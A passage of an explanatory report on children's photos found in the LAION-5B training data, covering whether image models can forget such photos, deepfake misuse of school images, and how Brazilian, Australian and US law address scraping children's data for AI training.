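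These cases show how much harm can come from a child's public photo, but they are weak evidence about training data. The tools had to learn from pictures of people how to make a convincing body and blend a face into it, but for teenagers, pictures of adults may be enough. The experiment by Creţu and colleagues suggests that children's photos in training data matter most when the person depicted is much younger than a teenager.

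Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has since recorded misuse of photos that schools had published. From January to March 2026 it received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that used images from official school websites and social media pages to target schools and their staff. Much of the material, which appeared on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, was AI-generated, including sexualised deepfakes and face swaps. The number of reports is not a count of children, and some of the people depicted were staff. On 28 July the commissioner urged schools to review how they share images.

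Human Rights Watch linked these reports to its 2024 finding, which also included photos from schools. Both problems arise because anyone can copy a photo from a school's public website, whether to build a dataset or to humiliate a pupil. But the accounts that eSafety described did not depend on the dataset. Taking the photo down from the school's website prevents new copies for either purpose, whereas deleting the link from LAION-5B does not stop a classmate from copying the photo from the school's page.

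Human Rights Watch has better evidence that a stranger could use the dataset to find a child, because Han found the identifying details in the entries themselves. This danger doesn't involve an image generator.

### Whether a model can forget a photo

Human Rights Watch wrote that current AI models "cannot forget data they were trained on", even after someone removes the data from the dataset. A developer can be sure of removing a photo's influence by retraining the model without it. CompVis reports that training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 chips, or more than three weeks with all of them running. No developer is likely to retrain a model for one family, let alone for each family that wants a photo removed.

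Researchers have found ways to reduce copying with less computation. Joo and colleagues' method changes how Stable Diffusion uses the words of a prompt while making a picture, which steers it away from memorised images. The method doesn't change the model itself, so anyone running an open-weight copy can leave the protection out.

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, came closer to making models forget. They located and altered the parts of several autoregressive models that memorised most, which sharply reduced the number of training images they could extract and barely affected picture quality. This lowers the risk across the training data as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee the removal of a particular child's photo. It also doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Human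 Rights Watch is therefore close to right in practice that models cannot forget their training data, though "cannot" is too strong.

Human Rights Watch saw a particular harm for First Nations families, because many of them restrict photos during mourning. A family may need such a restriction decades after a developer trained a model on the photos, when nobody can recall all the copies.

Evidence from Stable Diffusion suggests that a model is unlikely to reproduce any given photo of the First Nations children that Han found. The risk may be higher for the more unusual photos, such as one of three boys in traditional body paint, because the three one-off pictures that Imagen reproduced were among the most unusual in its training data. A grieving family also has no good way to check whether a model has memorised a photo, because failing to extract it would not rule that out.

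## What law Human Rights Watch asked for and what followed

Human Rights Watch used Han's findings to ask governments for three legal changes: a ban on scraping children's personal data into AI systems, a ban on digitally copying or manipulating a child's likeness without consent, and a way for harmed children to seek justice and a remedy. Brazil has since passed a broad law on children's safety online, and Australia has drafted a privacy code for children, but neither text mentions scraping photos for AI.

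### Why deepfake bans were not enough

When Han published, two bills in Brazil's Congress already aimed to ban sexually explicit AI images made without the person's consent. In Australia, Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus had just introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes of adults. It did not cover children because the Criminal Code already treated such images of them as child abuse material. Human Rights Watch called the Brazilian efforts urgent but wrote that they "only tackle one symptom of the deeper problem", which is that almost nothing protects children's personal data from misuse.

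A ban on sexual deepfakes applies only after someone has made or shared an image, and only to one kind of image. In Just Security, Han listed harms that such a ban would not cover. Scammers had cloned children's voices to demand ransom from their parents, and other people had made videos in which missing or murdered children seemed to recount their own deaths. She told Roytburg that lawmakers should keep children's data out of AI systems completely, an approach she called "futureproof".

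The proposed scraping ban has no exception for parents who agree. Human Rights Watch explained in its July 2024 submission to an Australian Senate committee on AI that the way companies develop and use the technology does not let children or their guardians meaningfully consent. A parent who agrees to AI training can't know how people will later use the model.

The ban on copying a child's likeness fits the reported school cases better than the scraping ban, since the perpetrators took photos straight from the girls' profiles. It is also very broad. Human Rights Watch objected to the manipulation of real children's likenesses "into any kind of deepfake" and proposed no exceptions for parody, film-making or a teenager's harmless edit of a friend's picture. Any legislature that adopted the idea would have to decide which uses to exempt.

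### What Brazilian law already required

Han also told Roytburg that Brazilian law prohibits processing a child's personal data without a guardian's consent. If that were the whole rule, collecting the 170 Brazilian photos would already have been illegal. But Human Rights Watch had written a day earlier that the same law does not protect children enough, and it did not explain what was missing.

The law in question is Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD). Article 14 requires anyone who handles the data of children and adolescents to act in their best interest, and to get specific consent from a parent or guardian for children. Brazilian law counts only people under 12 as children, so the consent rule does not cover the teenagers in Han's sample. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) loosened the rule in its Statement 1/2023, which lets an organisation rely on other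 legal grounds, such as its own legitimate interests, as long as the child's best interests prevail. Furtado and Terada, lawyers at the Brazilian firm Opice Blum, see the statement as an early signal of the country's current approach to children's data.

Han's summary was therefore too strict, but her organisation's complaint is better supported. A scraper can argue that it needed no consent, and a regulator then has to weigh the child's interests case by case. That argument would probably fail for a newborn's name and hospital, but a ban would settle the question in advance.

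On 2 July 2024 the ANPD used existing law to provisionally ban Meta from training AI on the personal data of its Brazilian users. Human Rights Watch told the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that the order followed its own research and that two of the ANPD's arguments reflected its recommendations. The arguments were that scraping exposes children to harm and that an organisation should use personal data only for the purpose for which people shared it (purpose limitation).

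This is Human Rights Watch's own account, and it shows that the two organisations reasoned alike, not that one influenced the other. Meta had changed its privacy policy only days before the order, which gave the ANPD a separate reason to act. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August 2024, after Meta accepted a compliance plan that kept data from under-18s' accounts out of training. The plan did not cover pictures of children that parents post from their own accounts, and parents had posted many of the photos Han found.

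In April 2024, before Han published, Brazil's National Council for the Rights of Children and Adolescents gave itself and the human rights ministry 90 days to write a national policy on children's rights online. Human Rights Watch asked them to include both bans. The deadline slipped from July to October, and the government created a policy of this kind in March 2026, by a decree that also implements the new law on children's safety online (Government of Brazil, 2026).

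### Brazil's Law 15.211

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch urged Brazil's Senate to act on a proposed law about children's rights online. It did not name the bill but almost certainly meant *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022* (Senado Federal, 2025), which Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced in 2022, before Han's finding. Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, describes a civil-society campaign for the bill that ran from 2022 to 2025 and crossed political divisions. The bill became Law 15.211 on 17 September 2025 and took effect six months later. Human Rights Watch supported the bill, but the final text does not include the scraping ban the organisation wanted.

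*Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) covers digital products and services aimed at children or likely to be used by them, wherever the provider is based. Its closest provision to a scraping ban is a paragraph of Article 7 that forbids these providers to process children's data in a way that causes, facilitates or contributes to a violation of the children's privacy or other rights. Depending on how the ANPD interprets this rule, a company whose image generator is popular with teenagers could break it by training on private family photos. The rule probably does not apply to LAION, because children are unlikely to use its table of links.

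Congress wrote much more specific rules about advertising, and it could have written an equally direct rule on AI training. The law bans companies from profiling children's behaviour to target advertisements at them, so no one has to argue about whether a particular profile violates a child's rights.

The law's rules on likenesses deal mainly with sexual material. Platforms may not promote or pay for content that sexualises children, and providers must remove and report apparent sexual abuse. The government later issued Decree 12.976 of 2026, which bans "deep nudes", or faked nude images of real people, and requires intimate content to be removed within two hours, according to a presentation by Undime, an association of municipal education leaders. Human Rights Watch considered measures of this kind urgent but incomplete. A victim of a non-sexual deepfake can use the new law only if the picture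 falls into another category it lists, such as bullying.

The law comes closest to meeting the demand for a remedy by letting a victim, a victim's representative, a prosecutor or a children's rights organisation require a provider to take down harmful content without going to court. But this procedure covers only listed kinds of content, including sexual abuse, violence, harassment and pornography, so it does not apply to an ordinary birthday photo in a training dataset. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company group's revenue in Brazil, but they do not compensate the child, whose family would have to bring a separate civil claim.

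The decree that implements the law adds a centre, run by the Federal Police, that receives reports of digital crimes against minors from across the country, according to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm. The decree also treats AI systems that allow sexually explicit interactions as pornography, so providers have to restrict children's access to them, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2026). This provision protects children who use AI, whereas Han was concerned about children whose photos AI developers use.

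The law moves some responsibility away from parents. Instituto Alana points out that under the earlier rules, families often had to adjust privacy settings, monitor use and report violations without the information or tools to do so. Han made a similar argument against LAION's view that families should take their photos down. The ANPD oversees the new law and can issue further rules (*Eca Digital (English)*, ANPD, 2026). It could still shift responsibility in AI training too, by specifying what Article 7 forbids.

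### Australia and the United States

Australia had also begun work on a privacy code for children before Han's finding. A government review of the Privacy Act recommended the code in 2023, and the government agreed, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, in *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (OAIC, 2026). In July 2024, Human Rights Watch asked the government to write all three of its demands into the code, and asked the Senate committee to recommend them for any new rules on AI.

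In December 2024, Parliament amended the Privacy Act and gave the OAIC two years to produce the code. The same amendments let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. Some families may now have a remedy, but they would first have to discover that someone had copied a photo and identify them.

The OAIC released its draft, *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (OAIC, 2026), on 31 March 2026. Several of its general rules would restrict AI training on children's photos, even though the draft does not mention it:

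- A company could collect a child's personal information only if this was consistent with the child's best interests. It could get the information from someone other than the child only if asking the child was unreasonable or impracticable. Scrapers always collect from someone else.
- With limited exceptions, a company would need consent to use the information, and a parent would have to give it for a child under 15. The consent would have to be for one distinct purpose and would expire after 12 months at most.
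- A child, or the parent of a child under 15, could ask a company to destroy the child's information. The company would normally have 30 days to respond, and removing the name from a record would not be enough.

The consent rule fits AI training badly because a model keeps what it has learned after the 12 months end. The draft also leaves open whether a company asked to destroy a photo would have to do anything about a model it had already trained on that photo.

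Developers could argue that using a child's photo meets the best-interests test. The OAIC tells companies in its explanatory statement to consider the risk of exploitation and any disproportionate effect on particular groups, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. But it adds that a company's commercial interests may be compatible with a child's best interests. A developer could claim that one photo among billions harms nobody, and cite the evidence that a single photo has little effect on a model.

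The draft's scope is a larger problem. It covers social media, messaging services, games and websites that children are likely to use, along with services that are mainly about children, such as family photo-sharing apps and school management systems. But it applies to a company's activities only "to the extent" that they consist of providing such a service. The OAIC gives the example of a bank whose pocket-money app would fall under the code while its home-loan app would not. Without an explicit ban, an AI company could similarly argue that the code covers its chatbot, which teenagers use, but not the separate activity of scraping training data from the web.

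Human Rights Watch asked again for a ban in July 2026, after the consultation on the draft had closed. It urged the government to ensure that the final code "explicitly prohibits" scraping children's photos and personal data for AI training, and to prohibit copying or manipulating their likenesses. The OAIC's page on the code, *Children's Online Privacy Code*, which covers consultations up to August 2026, lists registration as still to come, with a deadline of 10 December. It is therefore unknown whether the final text will mention AI training.

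Han made the same three demands of the US Congress in Just Security. The federal statute on children's data is still the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. It requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining COPPA*), so it does not help a child whose grandparents posted the photo.

### Whether a scraping ban could work

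Scraping software collects photos without identifying the people in them, and programs designed to detect children still miss many of them. Anyone who scrapes the web at scale would violate a ban that punished every mistake. If the ban punished only those who knew they were collecting children's data, scrapers could avoid it by not checking. A workable law would probably require reasonable precautions, such as skipping school websites and family blogs, deleting names from captions, and acting on reports.

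Under the Australian draft, a service that does not want to check its users' ages may give all of them the protections meant for children. A scraping law could avoid the problem in the same way, by requiring scrapers to leave out photos of any identifiable private person, whatever their age. Human Rights Watch has asked that AI regulation protect everyone's data, but its proposed scraping ban covers only children. A wider ban would also weaken developers' models more, since filtering out children alone made image generators worse at harmless subjects in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues.

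Human Rights Watch cites LAION's clean-up as evidence that this is feasible, but the clean-up dealt only with links that Han had already found. In its releases and submissions calling for the ban, Human Rights Watch does not explain how a scraper should recognise a child.

A law about children's data may also fail to protect adults whose photos were taken when they were children. The oldest photos Han found date from 1994, and a baby photographed that year turned 30 in 2024. Under the Australian draft, the right to have information destroyed belongs to the child, or in some cases to a parent, so it appears to end when the child turns 18. Many people will learn only as adults what their parents posted.

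California's main privacy law exempts information that is already public, and Brazil's LGPD waives consent for data that people have clearly made public themselves. The Brazilian exemption is a poor fit for many of the photos Han found, because relatives and schools posted them, not the children. Human Rights Watch relies on the principle of purpose limitation, since families posted the photos for relatives and friends. This is a sound reason not to treat every public photo as free for any use, but lawmakers would have to add the principle to statutes that now exempt public information.

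Brazilian and Australian law would be hard to apply to LAION itself. Brazil's new law bases fines on revenue in the country or the number of registered users, and LAION, a German volunteer group that distributes a table of links for free, has little revenue there and few registered users. Australia's Privacy Act generally exempts organisations with a turnover of A$3 million or less, and the draft code would apply only to organisations the Act covers. Even a commercial scraper can be difficult to pursue from abroad. In 2021 the OAIC ordered Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of pictures of faces, to stop collecting images of Australians and destroy those it held. In 2024 the regulator decided to take no further action against the company.

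European law is the more obvious basis for action against LAION, a German nonprofit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to organisations established in the EU, whatever the nationality of the people in their data, so a family in Perth or Santa Catarina can invoke it against LAION. Brazil and Australia have more power over the companies that train models and sell them to local users, as the ANPD's order to Meta showed. For regulating those companies, a ban on training with children's photos would be more useful than a ban on collecting them.

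Regulators would then need to know what is in the training data, but Human Rights Watch's three demands do not include a right to inspect private datasets. Without such a right, a ban would mostly affect open datasets such as LAION's. The new Brazilian law and the Australian draft both require companies to assess the risks of some uses of children's data and to give those assessments to the regulator on request. If regulators decide that these duties cover AI training, they could at least ask a company whether it looked for children's photos before it trained a model.
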